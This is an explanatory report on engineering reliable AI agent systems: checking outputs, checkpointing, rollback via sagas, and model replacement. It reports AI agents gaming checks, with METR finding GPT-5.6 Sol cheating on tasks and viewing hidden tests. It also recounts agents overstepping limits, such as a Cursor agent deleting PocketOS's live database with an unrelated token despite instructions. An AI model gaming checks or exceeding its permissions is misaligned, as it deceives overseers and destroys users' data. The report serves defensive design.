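When the checker and the agent make the same mistake, the error passes the check by accident. An agent can also satisfy a check without doing what the check was meant to test, for example by changing an invoice line so that the total matches. Figures from METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 show how large the effect can be.

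| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The model and the tasks were the same in all three rows. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is very wide. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

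A catch rate measured on honest mistakes does not apply when an agent works towards passing the check. Honest mistakes vary, so some happen to break the check's rules and get caught. When the agent is aiming to pass, its wrong outputs are mostly ones that the check accepts. Retrying makes this worse, because the agent learns more about what will pass from each rejection.

### Making checks fail differently

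Exact checks in ordinary code do not misread invoices as a model does, but they can rely on figures the model has already misread. Because the agent misread all the amounts on the German invoice in the same way, the lines still add up to the total. Comparing the total with the purchase order would expose the mistake, because the company recorded €1,250 there before the invoice arrived. Even the same model could notice the difference if it also received the order, while a second model from another AI company might repeat the mistake if it received only the invoice.

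Experiments with agents also support looking for new evidence. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a system called BLACKSWAN, which writes down ways that a proposed action could be wrong before it looks for evidence of them. Asking how the action could be wrong helped only when the system wrote down its suspicions first. On failed tasks, each BLACKSWAN check looked up an average of 0.91 pieces of information that the agent had not already read, compared with 0.26 for a rival system, ACCORD. No check had looked at the application containing the fault in 53% of ACCORD's failures and 11% of BLACKSWAN's.

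GLM-5.3-flash already completed 77.5% of the tasks without such checks, and BLACKSWAN was the only system that improved on that result. With BLACKSWAN, the most frequent remaining error was that the agent never made a required change. A check on proposed actions cannot catch this, because there is no action to examine. The invented company would need a separate list of the invoices it received to find one that the agent never processed.

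Hidden tests make it harder for an agent to tailor its output to the check, because it knows the requirements but not the particular test cases. This works only if the tests stay hidden, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol obtain information about tests it was not meant to see. The tests therefore belong in a module the agent cannot access. If the agent's output fails a hidden test, the harness should reveal as little about the test as possible, although this also makes it harder for the agent to fix real errors.

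The company can test its checks by planting known errors in test invoices and counting how many each check catches. It should also count the errors that two checks both miss. If each check misses 20 out of 100 errors and their mistakes are independent, about four errors should get past both. If 12 do, the checks share a blind spot, and together they catch 88% instead of 96%. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share.

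The planted errors should resemble the agent's own past mistakes, because random changes to amounts may be much easier to detect. Catching planted errors is also little evidence that a checker would catch deliberate gaming. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), which tested a checking system with planted faults, acknowledges that its results do not show that the system would resist an agent trained to exploit it.

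A small test cannot establish a very low error rate. If the checks catch all 100 planted errors, they could still miss up to about 3% of such errors (at 95% confidence). Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability such software needs, no practical experiment can show that separately written versions fail independently. An invoice system needs far less reliability, but the company should still base its payment limits on the errors it has measured with the checks working together, not on the product of their separate catch rates.

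## Saving progress and undoing wrong actions

Some errors will get past every check, and the company will discover them only after the agent has acted on them. The company then needs a state saved before the mistake, so that it doesn't have to restart the run from the beginning, and a way to reverse what the agent has already done outside its own program. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency advises government bodies to build in rollback so that they can return an agent system to its last known safe state.

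### What a restart leaves unchanged

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the model's context from what the agent has changed. The harness can always restore the context by removing the later text. Files and databases that the company controls can be restored if the company kept a copy. The harness can restore the outside world only partly, depending on the actions the agent took.

Restoring only the agent's context, or only the data it has changed, causes new errors. Suppose the hypothetical invoice agent fails at step 18, after scheduling the payment, and the harness restores the context from the end of step 15. That context contains no record of the payment, so the agent schedules a second one. If the company instead restores last night's accounts but keeps the current context, the agent writes to the supplier about a payment that the accounts no longer show.

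*AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the context and the agent's working environment together, while keeping a memory of the failed attempt. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can request to return to an earlier state, for example when its recent actions repeat without progress. It must give a reason, and it resumes with a lesson about what went wrong. Keeping the full record of a failed attempt risks the self-conditioning described earlier, but an agent with no record of the attempt may repeat it, so a short lesson is a sensible compromise.

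Some agents also keep a long-term memory across sessions. *ChronoMem* (2026) saves a new version of the whole memory after every change, and users can ask in ordinary language to go back to an earlier one. It is not designed to undo effects on outside services.

### Replaying a run without repeating it

Harnesses save progress in different ways. According to *MatOS* (2026), LangGraph, a widely used framework, stores states that a run can resume or branch from. DeepSeek's harness keeps an event log and only adds entries to it.

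The harness records each step's output in a log as the step finishes. If the run is interrupted at step 12, the harness reruns the program from the start, but for steps 1 to 11 it reads the recorded outputs instead of calling the model or the tools. Reusing recorded outputs matters more for agents than for ordinary programs, because a model might answer differently the second time. Replaying the log also repeats any mistake recorded in it, so after a failed check the harness should replay only the steps before the error.

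A crash can still leave a gap in the log. For example, the harness may fail after the bank receives a payment request but before the harness records the response. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) describes a log that gives every action a unique identifier and marks it as complete or incomplete. After a crash, the harness can find the incomplete entry but cannot tell from it whether the payment went through.

The usual solution is to send an identifier with the request. The bank stores each identifier it receives, and if one arrives again, it returns the original result instead of paying twice. Ordinary code should build the identifier from facts that stay the same, such as the supplier and invoice numbers, because the bank would treat a retry with a new identifier as a new payment. If a bank doesn't offer this protection, the harness has to look for the payment in the bank's records before trying again.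 *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) mentions a related system called ACRFence, which records the irreversible effects of a run and uses them to restrict what the agent may retry after a restore.

### How often to save

Saving takes time, but saving rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, calculated the best interval for long computer jobs. Let S be the time needed to save, F the mean time between failures and T the working time between saves. For each minute of work, saving costs S/T minutes. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves, so repeating lost work costs about T/(2F) minutes. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which gives

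T = √(2SF).

If saving takes one minute and failures occur every two hours on average, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 120), or about 15 minutes. Saving and redoing work lost to failures then each add about 6.5% to the running time. Young's own example was an IBM computer that took 15 seconds to save and failed about every 14.7 hours, for which the formula gives 21 minutes. Researchers and practitioners have used his result for fifty years, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024).

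Young assumed that failures occur at random and that the system detects each one almost immediately. He admitted that real failures tend to cluster, because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. For agents, the assumption of immediate detection is the bigger problem, because a wrong purchase order is less obvious than a crash. If errors are found only by a check at each save, every error means redoing the whole interval's work instead of half of it on average. The factor of 2 then drops out, which gives the earlier formula for spacing checks in another form, and the best interval in the example falls to about 11 minutes.

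If an error goes unnoticed past the next save, the latest saved state contains it. If errors can go unnoticed for up to two hours and the harness saves every 15 minutes, it has to keep about nine saved states to be sure of having one without the error. It can find that state by running the failed check on each one, starting with the newest.

The formula is of little use for the hypothetical invoice agent, because each step produces a small record that the harness can save with almost no overhead. It is more useful for a coding agent whose saved state includes a whole disk.

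### Changes that wait for approval

An action is easiest to undo before it takes effect. In a trial run, or dry run, a service reports what a request would do without doing it. With staged changes, the system collects the agent's proposed changes and shows how they differ from the current state. They take effect only when somebody applies them.

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recommend dry runs as part of a larger proposal. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the action in advance. Waiting to judge the result is safe only if people can undo it or limit the damage.

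GoEX offers two ways to undo a change to a database. With versioning, the database holds the change in an open transaction until the user accepts or cancels it. Cancelling is guaranteed to restore the database exactly, but other users may have to wait until the user decides. With reversal, the change takes effect immediately, and a model writes a second operation to undo it. Other users don't have to wait, but the model may write the wrong operation. GoEX therefore also has the model create a miniature version of the database and tests the action and its reversal there first.

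For requests to outside services, GoEX keeps a table of actions and their reversals. If an action is not in the table, a model proposes a reversal, and GoEX records whether it worked. The researchers say this policy allows the model "to be wrong at most once", but even one mistake is too many for a large payment. Developers can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to actions they know to be reversible. Even simple reversals need care, because "delete message" reverses "send message" only if it deletes the right number of messages.

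Some actions cannot be undone. GoEX can keep a copy of an email before deleting it, but it cannot take back an email after the recipient has read it. For such actions, it limits the agent's permissions instead. The paper describes a design and does not measure how often the reversals work.

### A failed invoice run as a saga

Keeping a database transaction open is practical for seconds, but not for a task that lasts hours or involves several organisations. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a saga, a series of short transactions that take effect one at a time. Each has a compensating action that can make up for its effects. If one of the transactions fails, the system runs the compensating actions for those already completed, in reverse order.

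Suppose the invoice agent marks the purchase order as invoiced and enters the debt in the accounts before it schedules the payment. The table lists its actions as a saga.

| Action | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mark the order as invoiced | Reopen the order | A note in the order's history |
| 2. Enter the debt in the accounts | Post a reversing entry | Two entries that cancel out |
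| 3. Schedule the payment for the next morning | Cancel it before the bank sends it | A cancelled payment |
| 4. File the documents | Remove them from the file | Nothing important |
| 5. Let the bank send the payment | Ask the supplier for a refund | A loss, if the supplier refuses |
| 6. Write to the supplier | Send a correction | A supplier who has read both letters |

In this run, the agent again picks the wrong one of two open orders, and the earlier checks miss the mistake. At action 4, the filing system rejects the documents because the delivery note shows a different order number. The harness cancels the payment, posts the reversing entry and reopens the order. It then restores the saved state from after step 5 and asks a person to choose the order.

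Undoing the steps in reverse order matters because if the harness reopened the purchase order first, another run could match an invoice to it while the wrong payment was still due to go out.

If action 3 had been an instant transfer, the company could not have cancelled it. An honest supplier might deduct the money from the next invoice, but a fraudster would keep it. The company should therefore put irreversible actions last, after everything else that could fail has succeeded. The letter comes after the payment because the harness can keep trying to send it until it succeeds. If the letter went first and the payment then failed, the company would have told the supplier something false.

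### Agents that can undo their work

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to teams of agents. In its example, agents book a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, and the compensating action for each flight, hotel and train booking is to cancel it. If the return flight falls through, the system cancels the bookings that depend on it and replans that part of the trip. The traveller still pays any cancellation fees, so compensation does not fully restore the starting point.

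Chang and Geng ran their experiments in March 2025, testing four models on four planning problems. One was planning a family dinner when a relative's flight is three hours late. Claude 3.7's new schedule broke four of the stated conditions, including that somebody must stay at home while the oven is on. SagaLLM stores such conditions outside the model's context and returns to the last saved state before replanning. The tests were about keeping a schedule consistent, so they give little evidence of how well the system would reverse real bookings.

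*STRATUS* (2025) describes a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. The system treats each attempted repair as a transaction and keeps a list of the actions taken. It then measures how serious the fault is to decide whether to keep the repair or have an undo agent reverse the actions. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), STRATUS repaired faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks. That figure compares whole systems, so the ability to undo may explain only part of the gain.

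*POLAR* (2026) argues that nobody can audit the rollback in SagaLLM or STRATUS until it has run. SagaLLM also uses a model to write the compensating actions to undo earlier steps, so these may contain mistakes. Before an action runs, POLAR works out a possible way to reverse it and rejects the action if it doesn't appear reversible enough.

Waghmare and Sufi say an agent's action can be exactly reversed only if somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes. About 62% of the tools change nothing. Of the 203 that do, they classified 31 (15%) as exactly restorable and 115 (57%) as irreversible.

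Even these figures may be optimistic. The researchers drafted the classification with help from AI. One of them then reviewed 148 of the tools, also with AI help, and his ratings matched the draft in only about half the cases. Most of his other ratings were more pessimistic. The 148 included all 31 tools that the draft had classed as restorable, but he put only two tools in that class.

Classifying actions this way also did not save people any work. In a replay of 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, a rule that used the classification and became stricter once the agent had read outside data would have asked for approval 1,904 times. A simple rule that asked before every change would have asked 1,895 times.

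### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The founder described the incident the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and the hosting company, Railway, later gave its own account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

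The agent was working in a test environment when it found that a login did not match, and it decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave full access to the account. With a single request, the agent deleted the volume that held the live data, which also made the backups unavailable. Crane says the whole thing took nine seconds.

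The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. A token with narrower permissions would have stopped it, and so would the 48-hour delay that Railway already applied to volume deletions made through its website, which gave users time to cancel. The agent used Railway's programming interface, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to that interface and to the deletion of backups.

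PocketOS first restored a backup that was three months old. People arrived to collect cars from its customers, who had no record of the bookings. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Abdelwahab mentions that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, which customers cannot restore themselves. The deletion was therefore not exactly reversible for PocketOS under Waghmare and Sufi's second requirement, even though the data survived.

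Fortune (2025) reported that, in an earlier case, an agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. After another incident, the owner of the education site DataTalks.Club got his data back from Amazon's cloud service within 24 hours. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, he then left the agent unchanged and added backups in more places, daily restore tests and protection against deletion.

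### What undoing costs

Keeping old versions takes up storage. Patil and colleagues suggest grouping actions and saving once per group, which uses less storage, but undoing one action may then undo others in its group. Delaying actions also has drawbacks. A payment that waits until morning may miss an early-payment discount, and private data that a customer wants deleted remains for another two days.

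Compensating actions can also fail. In the hypothetical saga, the bank might be unreachable when the harness tries to cancel the payment, and the money may have left the account by the time the harness can reach the bank again. Each compensating action needs its own log entry and identifier so that the harness can repeat it safely. It also needs information from the original step, such as the confirmation numbers and cancellation deadlines that Chang and Geng store in the travel example. If a compensating action keeps failing, the harness should tell a person exactly which actions it has reversed and which it has not. The company should also practise reversals in the bank's test system, for the same reason that the owner of DataTalks.Club tests his backups.

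Undoing a wrong action is hardest when other people or systems have already used the result. When PocketOS restored its old backup, its newer customers vanished from the database, but Stripe, the payment company, continued to bill them. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced a smaller version of this problem. An agent edited a file, somebody else added to it, and restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work. A method that compared all three versions kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

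Sagas are more exposed to this problem than ordinary transactions because each action takes effect before the whole saga is finished. While the wrong purchase order is marked as invoiced, another run might reject a correct invoice for it, and reopening the order doesn't reverse that rejection. SAFEFLOW maps which steps depend on which, so it can find and redo the later steps affected by a failure. The map covers only work inside the system, so if the finance director has already postponed another payment because of the wrong total, somebody has to tell her about the error.

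## Keeping AI components replaceable

A company cannot keep using a model after its provider withdraws it. OpenAI announced that GPT-5, o3 and several related models would stop accepting requests from other companies' programs on 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports that such forced model changes come about once a year and affect every product built on the model. The work each change requires depends largely on coupling, the degree to which changing or losing one component forces changes in others.

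### How a model becomes hard to remove

Coupling often begins with the prompts. Developers adjust the wording until the current model gives good results, so the prompts gradually come to fit that model. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a prompt as a behavioural specification that another model may interpret differently, for example by following some instructions more strictly. If the hypothetical invoice agent's prompt includes "ask a person if anything is unclear", one model might refer a few invoices a week to a person and its successor might refer hundreds. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes moving the application Tursio to newer models. The application's prompts grew from a few lines to a page, and the move took significant effort even though the developers had prepared test cases.

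Engineers at Google described the wider problem before language models became common. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) call it entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A machine-learning model combines all its inputs, so a change to one can alter how it uses the others.

The checks in an agent system can also come to depend on a particular model. MAKER, the system that solved the million-move puzzle, discards any answer longer than 750 tokens because long answers from its model were often wrong. If its designers switched to a wordier model, the same rule might discard many right answers. A catch rate measured on one model's mistakes may also not hold for another model.

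Sculley and colleagues also warn of undeclared consumers, which are systems that use a model's output without its operators' knowledge. Suppose the comparer in the invoice system adds a short explanation to each difference, and someone in finance builds a spreadsheet that searches these explanations for the words "freight charge". If a new model writes "delivery cost" instead, the spreadsheet shows that freight spending has fallen to zero. The developers never promised to keep that wording and don't know that anyone relies on it.

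Storing data and tools with a provider also makes a company more dependent on it. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists several OpenAI platform features due to close on 30 November 2026, including stored prompts, Agent Builder and the evaluations dashboard. A company that kept its test cases there would have to move them by that date, 11 days before the GPT-5 shutdown, just when it needed them to choose a new model. Fine-tuned models, which a customer has trained further on its own examples, stop working on the same day as the model they are based on.

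The company can also lose the knowledge of how the work was done. After two years of automated invoice matching, the only record of an old arrangement with a supplier might be a line in a prompt telling the model to ignore the second total on that supplier's invoices. If nobody remembers why the line was added, the company can't tell whether to keep it when it replaces the model.

### What happens when a model retires

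The broadest evidence comes from *When the Model Retires*. Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of the 22,555 changes found, 3,933 matched a model or service that had already shut down. Two people checked a sample of 300 matches and judged only 62% to be genuine replacements, so Kim used their labels to correct the estimates. About 82% of genuine replacements came after the shutdown date.

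According to Kim's abstract, these applications had already started to fail, but the checkers' labels support this for only some of them. The checkers classed 40% of the late replacements as repairs to a working service, 45% as planned changes with no fault mentioned, and 14% as tidying up lists of models. The search also used phrases such as "model_not_found", which may have favoured emergency repairs over quiet early changes.

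Longer notice seems to help. Only 14% of the changes came late when OpenAI gave one year's notice of the end of its Assistants API, compared with 79% to 97% for five Anthropic models withdrawn at 60 to 76 days' notice. However, 97% were late for an OpenAI preview model despite about six months' notice. The Assistants API is also unusual because replacing it meant rewriting code, which may have made developers plan ahead.

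Most changes were small. The median was 6 added lines for applications that only send prompts, 63 for those with tools or agents, and 693 for those with fine-tuned models. Line counts don't measure testing time, but developers may have done little testing, since only 4.5% of the descriptions mentioned a test suite. In 94% of cases, developers had to edit the program itself, usually because it contained the model's name.

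In 8% of the genuine replacements, the program had hidden the error from its users. For example, one application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. In other cases, developers changed the model's name and found that the new model rejected one of the old settings. GPT-5, for instance, accepted a "minimal" level of reasoning effort, but TecAdmin does not list that level among those GPT-5's replacements accept.

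A provider can also redirect a request to a different model without returning an error. Google planned to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December 2026. TecAdmin warns that programs would keep working, but their answers, speed and cost would change. For the invoice agent, this is more dangerous than an error message because the first sign of a problem might be a wrong payment.

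### Leaving less work for the model

Ordinary code can add up invoice lines, count open orders and apply a rule such as "query any difference above £50". If the company uses code for these steps, they will keep working when a provider withdraws a model.

A model can also write code once instead of doing the same job thousands of times. Suppose 12 large suppliers send 60% of the company's invoices as digital files with fixed layouts. A model could write a small program to read each layout, and a developer could review the program and test it on past invoices. These programs would then read the invoices without a model, so a hidden instruction in an invoice could not mislead a model at that stage.

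Somebody then has to maintain 12 programs, and one of them could read the wrong figures if a supplier moves a column. Each program should therefore reject any invoice that doesn't fit the expected layout or whose lines don't add up, and pass it to the ordinary reader. The developer also has to review the code carefully, because people often miss defects in code that has passed its automated tests.

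### Interfaces in business terms

Where the system does need a model, the other modules should request a business result. The order finder's interface contract already works this way, since it refers only to suppliers, invoice lines and purchase orders, not prompts or providers. Code behind the interface, called an adapter, translates each request into the format of whichever model the company uses. This follows Parnas's advice to hide a decision that is likely to change. Sculley and colleagues similarly recommend wrapping general-purpose packages in common interfaces to make them easier to replace.

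Many developers instead use a general layer that can send any prompt to any provider. Such a layer standardises the connection, but the prompts still suit one model and the surrounding code still has to interpret its answers. Kim found that 70% of the changes in code that already had such a layer came after shutdown, compared with 72% in code without one. Kim concludes that a layer makes the change smaller, but in the study's own data the median number of added lines was 20 with a layer and 8 without. Larger projects may be more likely to have a layer, so these figures cannot show whether it saves work.

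The interface should return only the fields in the contract. The model's explanations can go to a log that only the maintainers can open. That would have prevented the freight spreadsheet. If every program that reads the results has its own login, the company can list those programs before it changes anything.

The company should keep its prompts, tool descriptions, run records and test cases in its own storage, in formats that other software can read. It should also add a short note beside each unusual instruction to explain the reason for it. The most useful records contain the input, the model's output and what later turned out to be right.

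Providers usually offer dated versions of a model and a general name that may later point to a newer version. Pinning means requesting a dated version so that the model doesn't change without warning. The company should store the version, prompt and settings together as one numbered release, so it can trace a payment to the exact combination that produced it. A pinned version still becomes unavailable when the provider retires it. Kim suggests an automated test that compares the model names in a program with the providers' retirement lists and blocks new releases before the shutdown date.

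If the company hosted an open model on its own server, no vendor could retire the model. The company would have to run and secure the server, though, and might have to accept a less capable model.

### Changing the invoice agent's model

Suppose the provider announces that it will shut down the invoice agent's model in six months. The company first lists every module and outside program that depends on the model. To test a replacement, it also collects 2,300 past invoices whose correct outcomes it knows from human decisions and later events. If it used the old model's answers as the answer key, the test would mark the replacement wrong whenever it got an invoice right that the old model had got wrong.

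The developers use 300 of these invoices to adapt the prompts. With the old wording, the new model adds a currency sign to each total, which the format rules reject, and it refers 19% of invoices, instead of 10%, to a person. The developers revise the prompts and the adapter but don't change the interface.

The other 2,000 invoices form two test sets of 1,000 each. The company sets its acceptance thresholds before the first test so nobody can adjust them to fit the results. All the figures in the table are invented.

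| Measure | Threshold | Old model | New model, first test | New model, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices right before any check | At least 95% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| Wrong payments that pass all checks | At most 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Invoices sent to a person | At most 12% | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| Hidden instructions obeyed, out of 50 planted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model cost per invoice | At most 8p | 5p | 6p | 7p |

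In the first test, the new model makes fewer mistakes than the old one, but more of them lead to wrong payments. The old model got 50 invoices wrong, and the checks stopped 49. The new one gets 30 wrong, and the checks stop only 26, because the checking model belongs to the same family as the new model and shares some of its errors. The company switches to a checker from another developer and adds a comparison with the purchase order. It then retests the system on the second set of invoices, because it has adjusted the system to the first.

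If a test of 1,000 invoices produces one wrong payment, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5% (at 95% confidence), or about 0.3% if it produces none. To show a rate below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 invoices without a wrong payment.

The averages can also hide new mistakes. In the first test, the new model corrects 30 invoices that the old one got wrong, but gets 10 wrong that the old one got right. If 7 of those 10 come from suppliers who bill in two currencies, the company can send those suppliers' invoices to a person until it fixes the problem.

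After the second test, both models process each new invoice for three weeks, but only the old model's results take effect. The new model has a dummy payment tool that records its requests without sending them. A person checks every invoice on which the models' results differ, and a random sample of those on which they match, to look for mistakes that both models make. The new model then handles 5% of invoices, and later all of them, while the old one stays ready to take over until it is retired.

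Recorded cases work well here because each module has fixed inputs. An agent that chooses its own steps might ask for a document that the old model never opened, and the recording would contain no reply. To test such an agent, the company needs a simulated copy of its systems. Even in a modular system, the company should run some invoices through the whole chain, because a new reader may produce item descriptions that cause errors in the comparer.

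Six months is a comfortable period for this work. According to Kim, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, while OpenAI may give as little as two weeks for previews. The company could meet the shorter deadlines only if it already had its test cases. The recommended replacement may also change during the work. In mid-November 2026, TecAdmin listed GPT-6.1 Sol among the replacements for the retiring GPT-5 models, but by its December update the recommended replacement for GPT-5 itself was GPT-6.2 Sol. A replacement may also cost more. The suggested successor to GPT-5 mini cost $1.00 per million input tokens instead of $0.25, and $5.00 per million output tokens instead of $2.00.

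### The cost of neutrality

A system that treats all models alike may not use the features that make a particular model work best. In September 2026, the benchmark organisation ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives results for two harnesses.

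The standard harness has the same simple interface for every provider, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses the provider's own context management. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarizes long conversations, a step OpenAI calls compaction. The table shows the score and total cost at three of the six levels of reasoning effort.

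| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different levels of effort, but at every level the gap was at least 35 points and the neutral harness cost more. On the games that both harnesses solved, Astra finished about 3.7 times as fast with the Provider Adapter and used half as many tokens.

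OpenAI had investigated the cause two months earlier with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

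These results are strong evidence that a harness can waste much of a model's ability on long interactive tasks. They also make model comparisons harder to interpret. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the scores came from different harnesses. A company choosing between models could make the same mistake if it tested one in its provider's product and the other through a general layer.

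The 37-point drop with neutrality in these games may not carry over to ordinary work. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, and ARC Prize cautions that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. Memory also helps in them, because the player learns the rules over many actions. The order finder in the invoice system receives everything it needs in one call, so it has no earlier reasoning to preserve. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier history helped some models, because the history contained mistakes.

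The missing memory also doesn't have to come from the provider. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes an open-source harness that stores a game's history in text files, which the model searches with scripts it writes. It reports a score of 99.95% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% in ARC Prize's test. The result is self-reported and covers 25 games. The model could also run code, so the gain does not come from memory alone. Still, another provider's model could read the same text files, but a customer cannot read Astra's hidden reasoning or hand it to a different model halfway through a task.

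A reasonable compromise is to let each adapter use all of its provider's features while a module is running, but to require a finished result in the company's own format when the module ends. If the provider becomes unavailable during a run, the company loses at most one module's work.

To keep a second provider ready, a company needs a second adapter, another contract and security review, a second set of prompts, and regular tests of the unused route. Most developers have not needed a second provider when a model was retired. In Kim's study, only 8% of the changes that named the new model moved to a different provider. A small company should probably prepare first for a new version from the same provider, which it will almost certainly need. The business interface and test cases from that work would also make a change of provider faster.

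### OpenAI and Cursor

Providers also end access for reasons unrelated to a model's age. Cursor, the coding tool in the PocketOS incident, offers models from several companies. In June 2026, SpaceX announced a deal to buy the company behind Cursor for $60 billion, and completed it in August, according to Shah and Kalia of Reuters. SpaceX also owns xAI, a competitor of OpenAI. The change of owner gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel its contract with Cursor.

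OpenAI announced on 28 August that it intended to withdraw its models from Cursor. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposes 12 November as the last day of access, giving 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* adds that OpenAI would not supply any future models in the meantime.

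Cursor was well placed to cope with losing OpenAI as a supplier. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* reports an estimate by Cursor's co-founder that OpenAI accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's model traffic, and users could choose Claude or another model from the same menu. They could also connect their own OpenAI account, but this would work only for supported chat and agent requests, not for autocomplete, background agents, automations or the command-line version. People who asked a model questions could therefore switch easily, but those who had built automated work on OpenAI's models through Cursor would have had more to rebuild.

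The cutoff did not happen. According to Business Today's *OpenAI reverses course, keeps GPT 6 models on SpaceX owned Grok Build*, OpenAI briefly extended access beyond 12 November, and the two companies then reached a new agreement. The agreement keeps OpenAI's models on the platform, which the article calls Grok Build, and adds protections on how customers use the models and their output. The case therefore doesn't show how long a replacement takes. Any customer that rebuilt its automations before November did so unnecessarily, though it could not have known this in advance.

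### The US Defense Department and Anthropic

The US Defense Department had to replace Anthropic's Claude, the first AI model approved for classified military networks. In early 2026, the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. He also designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from using its products in their work for the department.

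The replacement took longer than six months. On 10 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, just over seven months after the order and more than five weeks after the deadline.

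Accounts of the final months differ. Michael said that the work on Maven, an intelligence and targeting platform operated by Palantir, had moved "months ago". MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites several people who said the department was still using Claude for research, intelligence and operations in the week before the October announcement. Both could be true if Claude remained in systems other than Maven.

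According to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report from March, systems that ran on Claude would need new security certification before they could return to military networks. One contractor expected this to take months, and the head of another company said replacing an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The department evidently moved faster than the longer estimate, though the reports don't explain how.

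Maven also contained many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code. One source said Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software. Other developers expected to lose the agents they had made for searching large amounts of data, and some staff went back to searching by hand in Excel. The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* quotes Michael himself as saying of Claude, "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop."

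The department also had to find out where it was using the model. After the order, it told its contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic. An earlier inventory would have saved some of that time. People who hoped the order would not last caused further delay. Some staff were still creating new workflows with Claude in March, and an information chief at one federal agency planned to move slowly, expecting a settlement before the deadline. No settlement came, and on 25 September Croxton (2026) reported in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the company had lost its legal challenge.

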